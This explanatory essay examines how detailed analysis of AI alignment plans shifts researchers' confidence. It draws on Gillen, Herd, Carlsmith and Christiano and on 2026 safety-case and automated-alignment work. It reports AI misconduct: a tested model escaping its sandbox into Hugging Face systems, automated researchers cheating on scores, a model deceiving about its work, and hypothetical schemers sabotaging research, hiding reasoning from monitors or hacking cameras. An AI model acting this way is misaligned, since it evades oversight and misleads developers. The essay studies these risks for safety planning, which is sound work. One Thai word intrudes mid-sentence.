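# How Working Through a Plan in Detail Can Lower Confidence in AI Safety

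## What changes when a plan is worked out in detail

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its central problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A system that does not is misaligned. Some researchers use a broader standard. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) refers to goals aligned with human interests, and a system that faithfully served a malicious developer would not meet that standard. A proposal for alignment is usually a plan, meaning a series of actions with a stated goal, stated means and some assumptions, a few of them unstated.

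People who work through an AI safety plan step by step sometimes become less confident in it than they were with only the outline, and sometimes more. Confidence here means credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. A feasibility estimate is a person's credence that a plan will reach its stated goal by its stated means, for example 40%.

### One researcher's account

Seth Herd studied human thought for about 23 years using neural network models of the brain and now works on alignment. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he had become more pessimistic after trying to picture the most likely path from current systems to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He expected that path to run through large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with additions loosely modelled on the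 brain.

His comment answered a post by Jeremy Gillen (2025), *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist its developers' efforts to correct it. Many alignment plans rest on the researcher Paul Christiano's hope that a roughly corrigible system will help its developers make it more corrigible. The "basin of attraction" is the range of imperfect systems that would improve in this way. Developers could then build, test and repair. Gillen compares them to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake trials can reveal leaks but not what a storm does to rusted bolts, so the builders also need a theory of how the lake and the ocean differ. For AI, the ocean corresponds to a laboratory in which the system has already run large research projects,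 redesigned parts of itself and thought at length about why it does what it does.

Gillen asks readers to do an exercise rather than take his word. They start from the most detailed account of intelligence they have, look for changes to the design that would pass every test and still produce unwanted behaviour at sea, and judge how plausible each one is. He did this several times with different accounts of intelligence and concluded that the build-test-repair plan was nearly certain to fail. He acknowledges that a person looking for flaws may collect wildly implausible ones and overestimate the risk, although someone who knows the intended design may also fail to imagine the unintended ones.

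Herd replied that he had done much the same exercise while writing *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025). In that essay, he imagines an assistant that starts out helpful, honest and harmless, and considers what happens once it begins to reason about why it pursues the goals users give it. Before the exercise, he had shared some of the optimism that Gillen attacks. He now agreed that there was not much of a basin, and thought the current path would more likely than not kill everyone.

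A reader cannot credit all of that change to the exercise. Herd wrote in the same comment that talking to Gillen "helped shift me in the pessimistic direction", and that he had asked for the talk because he was already trying to confront his deepest worries about alignment. Gillen names Herd as one of two people he had recently persuaded in conversation. The exercise and the conversation are therefore at least two possible causes, and they overlap because Gillen argued to Herd for doing the exercise.

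### Three estimates of success

Herd commented that the current path would probably end in disaster, that fairly small changes to alignment techniques might be enough to prevent it, and that people should meanwhile try to slow or stop AI progress. These views correspond to three estimates that discussions of pessimism often conflate: how likely a plan is to work as written, how likely it is to work after repairs, and how likely someone is to solve the problem by any means.

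*LLM AGI may reason about its goals* shows how much the first two can differ. Herd had hoped for years that an AGI of less than human ability would stabilise its stated goals by itself as it grew smarter, because an agent that cares about a goal has a reason to protect it from later change. After working through the reasoning such an agent would have to do, he now thinks this is unlikely by default. Before fixing its priorities permanently, the agent has a reason to ask which of its goals matter most, and in answering it may reinterpret them and then lock in the new interpretation. Herd still thinks developers might get theเสถียร result he hoped for if they made instruction-following the main target and then instructed the system to work out how to keep its goals stable, but he says he does not know whether that would work.

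Numbers make the relation between the estimates easier to see. Suppose a researcher gives a plan a 25% chance of working as written. If it fails as written, she thinks, repairs will save it one time in five. That one in five is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is the case. The definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

where the bar reads "given". Her estimate with repairs allowed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40. She also thinks that if the plan fails even after repairs, some other route will succeed half the time, which brings her overall estimate to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70.

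She then works the plan out in detail and cuts her estimate for the plan as written to 6.25%. If she leaves the other two judgements alone, the rest follows:

| Estimate | Before | After | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan works as written | 25% | 6.25% | 18.75 |
| The plan works after repairs | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Someone solves the problem by any means | 70% | 62.5% | 7.5 |

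The fall shrinks at each level because a repair or another route would recover part of the lost probability. If other routes succeed half the time, the 15-point fall lowers her overall probability of success by 7.5 points, to 62.5%. That is still a serious change, since her probability of overall failure rises by a quarter, from 30% to 37.5%. The 62.5% also assumes that the flaw she found doesn't affect the other routes. If they share it, their 50% chance of success would fall too.

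The line between a repaired plan and a different plan is partly a convention. A fix's probability belongs in the second row if she counts it as a repair, or with the other routes if she thinks it changes the plan's means. The bottom row stays the same either way. Two researchers who agree about every fact can therefore report quite different falls in confidence "in the plan", so it helps to settle what counts as a repair before comparing figures.

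"Solved" also needs a careful definition. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding or handling it. It counts the problem as solved only if people escape the bad forms of AI takeover, keep access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, and get a significant share of those benefits from the dangerous agents they have built. A lasting halt to AI development might count as success for someone who wants to prevent a takeover, but it would not be a solution by this definition. A forecaster who includes a halt among the "other routes" is answering a different question from whether the problem will be solved in this sense.

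Gillen and Herd disagreed on this point. Herd argued that nobody yet understands the problem well enough to be confidently pessimistic, and that this uncertainty left room for modest changes to current techniques to succeed. Gillen answered that such uncertainty may justify hope in general without justifying hope in any specific piece of work. He is right, because a researcher has to argue separately for how much of the probability in the table's bottom row belongs to the repair she is pursuing. But Herd needs only some share of that probability, and Gillen does not show that the share is negligible.

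Two versions of Herd's public profile differ in how confident he is about alignment but give the same estimate of humanity's survival. In one, he says that people could probably align an AGI built on language models so that it stays aligned even when it grows much smarter than they are. In the other, which cites the 2025 essay and is probably later, he says only that they might be able to. Both put humanity's chance of long-term survival "in the 50% range". Perhaps he never updated the number, but leaving it unchanged would also be consistent if he thought that other routes had become more promising or that the change was too small to affect such a rough estimate.

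### Several steps, and the direction they push

Most plans need several things to go right in turn. The chain rule gives the probability that all of them do:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The researcher's 25% might have come from a two-step outline in which tests reveal the system's flaw (50%) and engineers then remove it (50%). When she works out the detail, she notices two steps the outline didn't state. The correction has to hold in situations unlike the tests, and the system has to keep its corrected goals as it learns. If she gives each of these 50% as well, her estimate falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

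The same arithmetic can just as easily make someone more optimistic. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), Herd contrasts two well-known estimates of the danger from AI. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* splits catastrophe into six steps: people develop advanced AI, they give it dangerous levels of power, its goals are misaligned, nobody corrects this, it seeks power, and the result is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for these steps and got about 5%, which he had raised to more than 10% by May 2022. (To illustrate with made-up numbers, six steps at 60% each multiply to less than 5%.) Nate Soares instead listed three conditions that must all hold for a good outcome, concerning the state of the world, the technical problem and the conduct of the organisations involved, and put the probability of disaster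 above 90%.

Carlsmith broke disaster into steps and found it unlikely, and Soares applied the same method to success and found that unlikely too. Herd reports that he can reconcile both frameworks with his own estimate, but only with effort, and that accepting either one as it stands would move him far toward that framework's conclusion. What an analyst seems to discover about a plan may therefore depend partly on which outcome they chose to break into steps.

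### Inside view and outside view

All the estimates so far are inside views, which are built from the details of the case at hand. An outside view starts from how often similar past cases succeeded. A builder takes the inside view when she estimates the time for a kitchen by adding up the tasks, and the outside view when she looks up how long her last twenty kitchens took.

In his profile, Herd takes an inside view when he mentions the many scenarios he has worked through. He takes an outside view when he adds that people often get complex projects wrong on the first try, though he gives no count of projects to support this. Gillen wants readers to check their lists of flaws against shipbuilding and similar engineering tasks, which is also a partial outside view. There are no past AGI projects to consult, so an outside view depends heavily on which other projects one accepts as similar.

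Working out a plan in detail directly affects the inside view. It should change the outside view only if it shows that the plan belongs in a different group of past cases, such as engineering projects that nobody could test under working conditions. A researcher whose inside-view estimate of the plan's chance of success falls from 40% to 25% still has to decide how much weight to give that estimate relative to the record of similar projects.

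### Where a fall in confidence comes from

When analysis lowers a researcher's confidence, she has thought harder about what she already knew. She can point to the step that now looks worse and say why, and a colleague with the same information could check her reasoning. With news, she learns of something that has happened in the world. Herd gives an example of news that made him more hopeful. When the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, a statement of the principles it wants the model to follow, he judged that developers were somewhat more serious about alignment than he had thought and slightly lowered his probability of disaster. He admits that the size of such a revision is close to a wild guess. To get it right, he would need to know how much more likely the document was in a world heading for a good outcome than in one heading for a bad one.

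When an argument rests on the technology of its day, the effect of new facts can be hard to separate from the effect of closer analysis. Picturing the path ahead was reassuring in *Success without dignity*, an earlier essay than Herd's, which describes the shortest route from the models of the time to transformative AI as "relatively favorable". Those models had learned mostly by predicting text, with very little reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. According to the essay, heavy training on the outcomes of long tasks could make systems more dangerous. By 2025 Herd was treating reinforcement learning on long tasks as part of the default path. Someone who accepted the earlier picture and has since become gloomier for this reason is responding to a changed premise, not to a mistake in the reasoning.

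When low mood lowers someone's confidence in a plan, the signs are different. The person cannot name a step that has become less likely, their unrelated estimates fall too, and the estimates recover when the mood does. Herd's project of confronting his worst worries may well have lowered his mood. He says that he does not enjoy his conclusion and has worked hard to correct for his biases. A person can't offer much more than that from introspection, but it does not rule out mood as a cause.

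Social influence is the most likely alternative to analysis as an explanation in his case. A listener who hears an argument in conversation and then checks it himself is still doing analysis, with help. But he may learn only that a respected colleague is pessimistic. That may still be evidence, but two pessimists who relied on each other's views have not made independent judgements. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd lists motives for both optimism and pessimism. People look forward to a bright future, but they also grow attached to theories, to groups, and to an idea of themselves as brave enough to face doom. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* candidly describes a motive for pessimism. The writer, trained in mathematics and computer science, already expected wealth and respect from those skills, and wanted AI risk to be real because it would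 give the work cosmic significance.

Motives of this kind affect how hard people look for flaws. Herd cites a 2002 experiment by Dawson and colleagues in which participants chose which cards to turn over to test a rule, a standard puzzle. About 15% ordinarily chose the cards that could refute the rule, but about half did when the rule implied that they might die early. A researcher who is fond of a plan may for the same reason stop checking it too soon, and one who expects it to fail may check it more harshly than she would check a rival plan. Herd's comment doesn't give his probability for each step, either before or after he spoke to Gillen. Recording both could have helped him narrow down the causes of his own change.

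## How detail exposes hidden dependencies

The researcher's estimate fell from 25% to 6.25% because of two unstated steps. These were hidden dependencies, which are conditions a plan needs in order to work but its outline leaves out. Finding one should not lower her estimate if she had already allowed for such problems when she judged the outline.

### What outlines leave out

The simplest hidden dependency is a step the plan leaves out. Suppose a plan says that AI systems will do alignment research and that developers will use the results to build a safer successor. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, describes a step in between, in which somebody must combine all the results into an overall safety assessment. This assessment estimates the probability that the successor is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers to gain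 power. The estimate must be both low and calibrated, so that about one in a hundred systems given a 1% estimate actually schemes. If the successor will do alignment research too, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the generation after it.

Undefined terms can also hide a condition. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and takes "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk. Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Two researchers may endorse a plan to deploy only safe-enough systems even though one would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other only one in a million. Tests that would satisfy the first may be far too weak for the second.

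A plan's requirements can also conflict. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intent. A plan might ask monitors to read the reasoning and also ask graders to penalize any bad intent they see there during training. The model could then learn to keep bad intent out of what it writes, and the monitors would miss it. OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see the reasoning at all, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). Developers who follow this advice give up using the reasoning for automated grading so that it stays useful for monitoring.

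Some plans would work if there were enough time. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) points out that the hardest faults may appear only when a system works for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Work on capabilities gets faster feedback. A sound method for removing a fault could therefore arrive after developers have built the next, more capable system.

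Other people's choices matter most in plans to slow down. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor alignment results. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic respond by holding back its own larger models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another company caught up. This exception makes the proposal more realistic, but it also lets any one competitor end the pause.

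Finally, some checks work only if the system under examination is already trustworthy. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is trustworthy, and a trustworthy model always passes a certain test. If an untrustworthy model would recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, then after a pass

P(trustworthy | pass) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.82.

The developer has learned almost nothing from the test. If an untrustworthy model would pass only 10% of the time, the same result would raise the probability that the model is trustworthy to about 98%. A plan to test the model before using it therefore depends on how an untrustworthy model would behave in the test, which is hard to learn from the model itself.

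### Several steps on one assumption

When several steps rest on the same assumption, a plan's overall chance of success has to be calculated differently. Suppose a plan lists four steps, each with a 90% chance of success given the ones before it, for an overall chance of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. While working out the details, a researcher notices that the plan relies on an AI system's written reasoning twice. A monitor reads it to stop dangerous actions while the system works, and reviewers read it afterwards to find sabotage in the finished product. She gives each of these new steps a 70% chance of success.

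If the two are independent, her estimate falls to

0.656 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.32.

But perhaps both steps succeed whenever the written reasoning is an honest record, and both fail when it isn't. Then she should count that condition once:

0.656 × 0.7 ≈ 0.46.

In the chain rule, the probability of the second new step given the first is 1, not 0.7. Using 0.7 counts the same doubt twice and lowers the plan's estimated chance of success by 14 percentage points.

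For backups, the effect is reversed. Suppose two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and the plan needs only one to work. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If they share a weakness and miss the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second safeguard adds nothing. A researcher who discovers a shared assumption therefore has to check whether the plan needs all of the affected steps or just one before she can tell whether to raise or lower her confidence.

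### The plan to automate alignment research

The plan to have AI systems do alignment research contains nearly all of these dependencies. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith works through it at length. He takes the plan seriously because humans will probably run out of time if AI systems greatly accelerate work on AI capabilities while safety research still depends on a small number of slow humans.

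Carlsmith's target is an AI system that can safely do all the intellectual tasks of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a phrase he takes from the researcher Jan Leike. He used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking how hard it would be for humans alone to align a superintelligence, but he now considers that the wrong question. An aligned superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, and weaker systems plausibly would too. Building an MVP is therefore no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and he thinks it is much easier. Here, detail makes the plan look more achievable, because it reveals an easier intermediate goal that someone thinking only about the final one would miss.

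He then sets out three requirements. Developers must be able to evaluate the research, they must avoid sabotage by scheming AIs (or get good work out of them anyway), and they must supply enough time, data, computing power and effort.

Some kinds of research are harder to evaluate than others. Some work aims to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model deceives its users. Other work resembles ordinary experimental science, where people have a good record of telling sound results from bad ones. Carlsmith worries about conceptual research, which nobody can check by experiment or formal proof before they have to rely on it. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing, which has left wide and lasting disagreement in fields like philosophy. Alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good, so Carlsmith asks who decides what counts as top-level research. AI assistants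 could break a judgement into smaller pieces, but he doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could assess new string theory that way, even with AIs debating the points in front of them.

Bowkis and colleagues go further, arguing that the plan could produce persuasive but catastrophically wrong safety assessments even if no AI is scheming. They say that alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so the results will contain errors that nobody detects. More research would not cancel out errors that all lean the same way. Carlsmith partly agrees. He says that combining varied evidence into an accurate risk assessment is itself a conceptual task, but he is cautiously optimistic that it won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. The two works therefore differ mainly over whether people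 can make that final judgement well enough, and neither settles the question.

A scheming system would make every part of this worse. It could sabotage its research, hold back its best work, or behave well when observed to distort the evidence about itself. Carlsmith sees three ways to get past this problem. Early AI researchers may simply not scheme, developers may detect and prevent scheming, or they may extract useful work from schemers under very strict checks, an option he finds frightening. He thought it quite unlikely that the models at the time were scheming, and expected that the first capable AI researchers might resemble those models if such researchers arrived soon. That argument has since weakened somewhat. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. Such deception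 is not scheming for power, but it makes a resemblance to current models less reassuring.

Carlsmith admits he has nothing clever to offer on resources. The field is young, so there are few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Adapting an AI system to a specific job takes a lot of tedious engineering. Even a working automated researcher might arrive during a rapid acceleration in AI, with too little time left to use it. Getting more time would depend on companies and governments choosing to slow down.

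He still thinks there is "a real shot". Much alignment research can be tested by experiment, and companies have commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems in fields such as biology. Most importantly, developers could first automate the research they can test, then use it to run huge numbers of experiments on methods for checking the rest. He gives no overall probability and calls failure on any of the three requirements worryingly plausible. That is compatible with "a real shot", since three independent requirements at 70% each would have about a 34% chance of all being met.

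### A test of the measurable part

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues reported a trial of one piece of this plan, done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They built automated researchers from the model Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five automated researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. For each attempt, a researcher described a training method before seeing any outcome, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and submitted it to a separate evaluator.

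The evaluator measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved on a benchmark, a standard set of test items:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 out of 1 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean so that a method could not score well by improving only some of them. With two benchmarks, closing half of each gap gives 50%, but closing 90% of one and 10% of the other gives only 30%.

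For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers never saw. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in nearly all cases, when another AI system probed for the fault in conversation. In another early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, this approach reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. Fixing one fault can worsen another, so in that trial Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made one of the ten significantly worse.

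Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours and covered seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. They acknowledge that this comparison favours the machines, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the automated score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. More importantly for the plan, automated researchers that started from a human idea did about as well as those that chose their own direction. A planner who had listed "experts set the direction" as a necessary step could remove it, at least for problems this well defined.

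The study bears on the part of the evaluation requirement that concerns faults people can already measure. It is also somewhat encouraging about resources, since an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. It does not address conceptual research, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their appendix also shows that, although they disqualified methods that clearly damaged general ability, the samples were small enough that a drop of ten points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them.

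The study also provides little evidence about sabotage. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by automated researchers that retrained the same model to get a luckier score, and no winning method came from cheating. But the automated researchers weren't trying hard to escape detection, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspected cases. If that model were untrustworthy, its verdicts on its own copies would be weak evidence.

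A reader should therefore raise her estimate for the measurable work by more than her estimate for the whole plan. For example, she might have put the chance of successfully evaluating measurable research at 70%, and the chance of then doing the same for conceptual research at 50%. Raising the 70% to 90% lifts the chance of evaluating both from 35% to 45%. The gain for the whole plan would be smaller still, because the plan also depends on avoiding scheming and having enough resources.

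### Safety cases

Developers can find some of these dependencies by writing a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each.

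Writers reveal their assumptions when they have to explain why their evidence is enough. For example, a writer might claim that a model in training cannot harm anyone outside the company because it runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and a team of testers failed to break out. A reader can then ask whether the testers were as good at breaking out as the model will be by the end of training, which the phrase "we train in a sandbox" alone would not prompt them to ask.

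OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected properties emerge at each new level of capability. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI Issues Safety Guidelines for AI Training* (2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone else writes a dissenting report to identify weaknesses in the case, and the training team has to answer it. Any of the senior leaders reviewing the case can veto the run. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company starts a prepared plan to pause all affected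 training.

That last rule is useful because it requires the company to know which runs depend on which assumptions. The guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz did not know whether the guidelines would be enough, but thought fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of existing practice.

Putting claims side by side can also reveal that they share an assumption. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research, one of the outside assessors OpenAI engaged in November 2026, will examine: training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, demanding tests do not bring out subversion, models have not attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claim about internal use depends heavily on the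 one about detection. If a model could hide its reasoning, finding no attempts might mean only that nobody had noticed one.

### What only a trial reveals

OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests depended on the assumption that the agents would stay isolated, which the company learned was false in July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model gained access during testing to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now also monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and has teams of its strongest models search for ways out of its research systems.

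Anyone who asked what kept the agents away from the outside world could have named the sandbox and asked what would happen if it failed. They could not have determined by analysis whether these agents would escape that particular sandbox. A second assumption was about which work to monitor most closely. OpenAI said in August that it had focused its monitoring especially on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the highest-risk work.

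Some failures are harder to anticipate than an escape. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited access to a model built for very long tasks and saw unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and found that improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

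A careful reader of a plan can find missing steps, undefined terms, shared assumptions and reliance on competitors, because these are part of the plan's structure. The reader can also suspect that two requirements conflict, such as when fixing one fault makes another worse, but often needs an experiment to learn how badly. Finding out how often a monitor misses an attack requires measurement. Trials are the most reliable way to discover behaviour that nobody has thought to ask about, although imagining concrete failures in advance can catch some of it.

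Trials also have limits. Hugging Face bore part of the cost of OpenAI's trial. A scheming model might behave well in a small trial and badly later, and a full-scale trial of the most dangerous systems could cause the catastrophe the plan was meant to prevent. Gillen's shipbuilders have the same problem when they can test only on the lake. If a plan depends on a condition that trials can't safely confirm, its developers need either a good theoretical reason to expect the condition to hold or a design that stays safe when it doesn't.

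## Testing alignment proposals with failure stories

Gillen's shipbuilders cannot test in the ocean, but they can work out on paper how a ship might sink there. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) describes doing the same for AI systems by looking for a failure story, a concrete sequence of events, consistent with what people know about the world, in which an alignment proposal fails. He is most concerned with what he calls egregious misalignment, where an AI system strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it.

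Most techniques for preventing this depend on facts that nobody has established, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wants a training method that works whatever those facts turn out to be. He therefore rejects a proposal if he can tell one plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. He also rejects a proposal if the resulting AI would be too weak or too expensive to compete with AI built without it.

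He admits this bar may be impossibly high. But it speeds up the work, because thinking of one way a method could fail is usually easier than predicting how it will behave in practice. He can also use very simple imaginary cases, since a method that works in every case must work in those too.

### The procedure

Christiano alternates between proposing algorithms and trying to break them:

1. Propose a training algorithm that handles the failure stories found so far.
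2. Look for a plausible story in which it fails.
3. If no story comes to mind, specify the algorithm more precisely and look again.
4. If a story comes to mind but is vague, add detail and check whether it contradicts anything known about the world.
5. If the story holds up, repair the algorithm or discard it. If the story collapses, keep the algorithm and record any assumption that ruled the story out.

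The best outcome is a precise algorithm with no failure story, which researchers should then build and test. If every algorithm fails, Christiano tries to combine the stories into an argument that alignment is impossible, which would at least show where the difficulty lies. (Scenario scrutiny applies a similar exercise to policy plans.)

Step 4 could go on forever, because nobody can describe a world in full. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in a comment how Christiano knows when a story is good enough to act on. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible", so the burden of proof falls on whoever defends the proposal.

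He also says that as an algorithm becomes more concrete, it gets "easier and easier to tell a failure story". An outline like "AI assistants will help people judge the results" is hard to attack because its defender can always reply that good assistants would handle the problem. Once the outline specifies what the assistants see and how developers train them, that reply may no longer work.

For the same reason, failing to find a story means little while a proposal is vague. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a proposal has no consistent failure story. If it has one, she would find it 30% of the time from the outline and 90% of the time from a detailed version. If she searches and finds nothing, her probability that no such story exists becomes

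0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 59% for the outline, and

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91% for the detailed version.

Working out the details triples her chance of finding a failure story, from 15% to 45%. It also gives her much better grounds for confidence if she finds none.

### Three proposals and how they fail

Christiano's first example is training from human feedback. An AI system learns to predict what its cameras will show after any action. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches for plans whose videos people would rate highly.

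This works only if people can tell from a video whether a future is good. In Christiano's failure story, the system understands the world better than its judges do, and some plans gain influence in ways the judges cannot recognise. One such plan takes over the cameras and shows a fiction that looks better than any real future. The search selects it because it gets the highest rating.

Christiano then adds detail to see whether the story still makes sense. The system might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. If developers had asked it to design a computing cluster, it might corrupt the benchmarks they use to estimate the cluster's performance. He thought this kind of failure was fairly likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. He saw no contradiction in the story, and that was enough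 for him to look for another algorithm.

A commenter on the essay retells the story with dim-witted goblins as the judges. The goblins train a robot with human-level intelligence to assemble furniture, and reward it for the finished pieces they see on video. Because goblins lose track of things out of sight, the robot turns off the cameras and drags in furniture from the office next door, and the goblins reward it as if it had built the furniture.

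Iterated amplification, the second example, gives the judges AI assistants. The assistants break a hard question into easier ones and point out consequences that the judges would miss. This works only if the assistants can divide whatever the system knows into pieces they can handle.

In the failure story, training searches through a vast number of possible models of physics and settles on one that predicts the camera footage well. The model also predicts events off screen, such as what code a computer is running, and these predictions are commercially valuable. The search involved far more work than the trained system can repeat and too many intermediate results for it to store, so the assistants cannot retrace it piece by piece. Developers fall behind their competitors if they refuse to use the model, but if they use it, the system may find a plan in which unseen computers hack the cameras,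 and the assistants cannot access the facts that would expose it.

Christiano's confidence in this proposal fell as he worked on it. Until mid-2017 he thought something like iterated amplification might work without many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental additions. He recalls the objection coming up earlier, probably in 2016, in a discussion about how judges who know only one language could oversee a translation. He says the problem was less clear to him then because he did not know exactly what safe oversight required, and he had to work through many examples to find out.

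Imitative generalization, the third example, was meant to solve this. Training would search for an explanation of the world that people could understand, perhaps with help from assistants, and use to predict the same camera footage. They could then use it to work out whether someone had hacked the cameras. Christiano compared the explanation to a reference manual in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP.

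The proposal assumes that the winning manual will contain the facts people care about. In the failure story, the manual describes the world as atoms, and a simple procedure reads the footage directly off them. Training ranks manuals by

score = prior probability of the manual × probability it gives to the footage.

Longer manuals have a lower prior, and a section explaining which atoms make up a person adds length. If that section makes the prior 1,000 times smaller without improving the predictions, the manual without it is favored by a factor of 1,000. People end up with a manual that gives the positions of the atoms but not of the humans.

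When Christiano examined this story more closely, he found that it was impossible, because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate and could not simulate itself in that much detail. This added detail rescued the proposal only briefly. A real system would have to describe some of the world more roughly, and its rough concepts might still be alien to people. The revised story therefore had the same difficulty without the contradiction. Christiano decided that it could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

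### Why Christiano grew more hopeful

All three proposals had failed Christiano's test, yet in his essay he put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He told Filan it was about "50-50" that a good algorithm would let developers do something like deep learning without it killing everyone. The essay's figure is the chance of finding such a strategy, not the chance that it or any of the three proposals would work. A strategy can look sound to everyone who examines it and still have a flaw. Christiano expected even a good algorithm to need years of attempts to break it, and far more applied work than theory.

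He writes that ten years earlier he felt rather hopeless and would have given a much lower figure. He became more hopeful when he came to think that indirect normativity, which defines an AI's goal by what people would want after careful reflection, stated the problem formally. He then moved to evaluating an AI's actions rather than their outcomes, and began to believe that AI assistants could help people make better judgements than any human alone. Later these ideas began to look practical for machine learning, and imitative generalization looked like a plausible answer to the main remaining weakness of iterated amplification.

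Someone can therefore lose confidence in one algorithm after another and still become more hopeful about the problem, if they learn from each failure what the next algorithm has to do. Christiano also argued that for problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, people usually find either a solution or a clear explanation of why there isn't one. He expected the same of the worst-case version of alignment and saw no good reason to think it impossible.

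Christiano is recalling these probabilities from memory, without a record from the time. He says the 50% was based on a "soup of optimistic intuitions", and that much of his progress may have been rediscovering what others already knew. He told Filan that critics expected the method to send him round in circles for years until he gave up. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai asked why the history of cryptography did not make him more pessimistic, since cryptographers also try to anticipate every attack. Christiano thought theorists could usually describe the attacks that practical systems left open, but conceded that he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases where careful analyses had been subtly wrong.

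### Debate and obfuscated arguments

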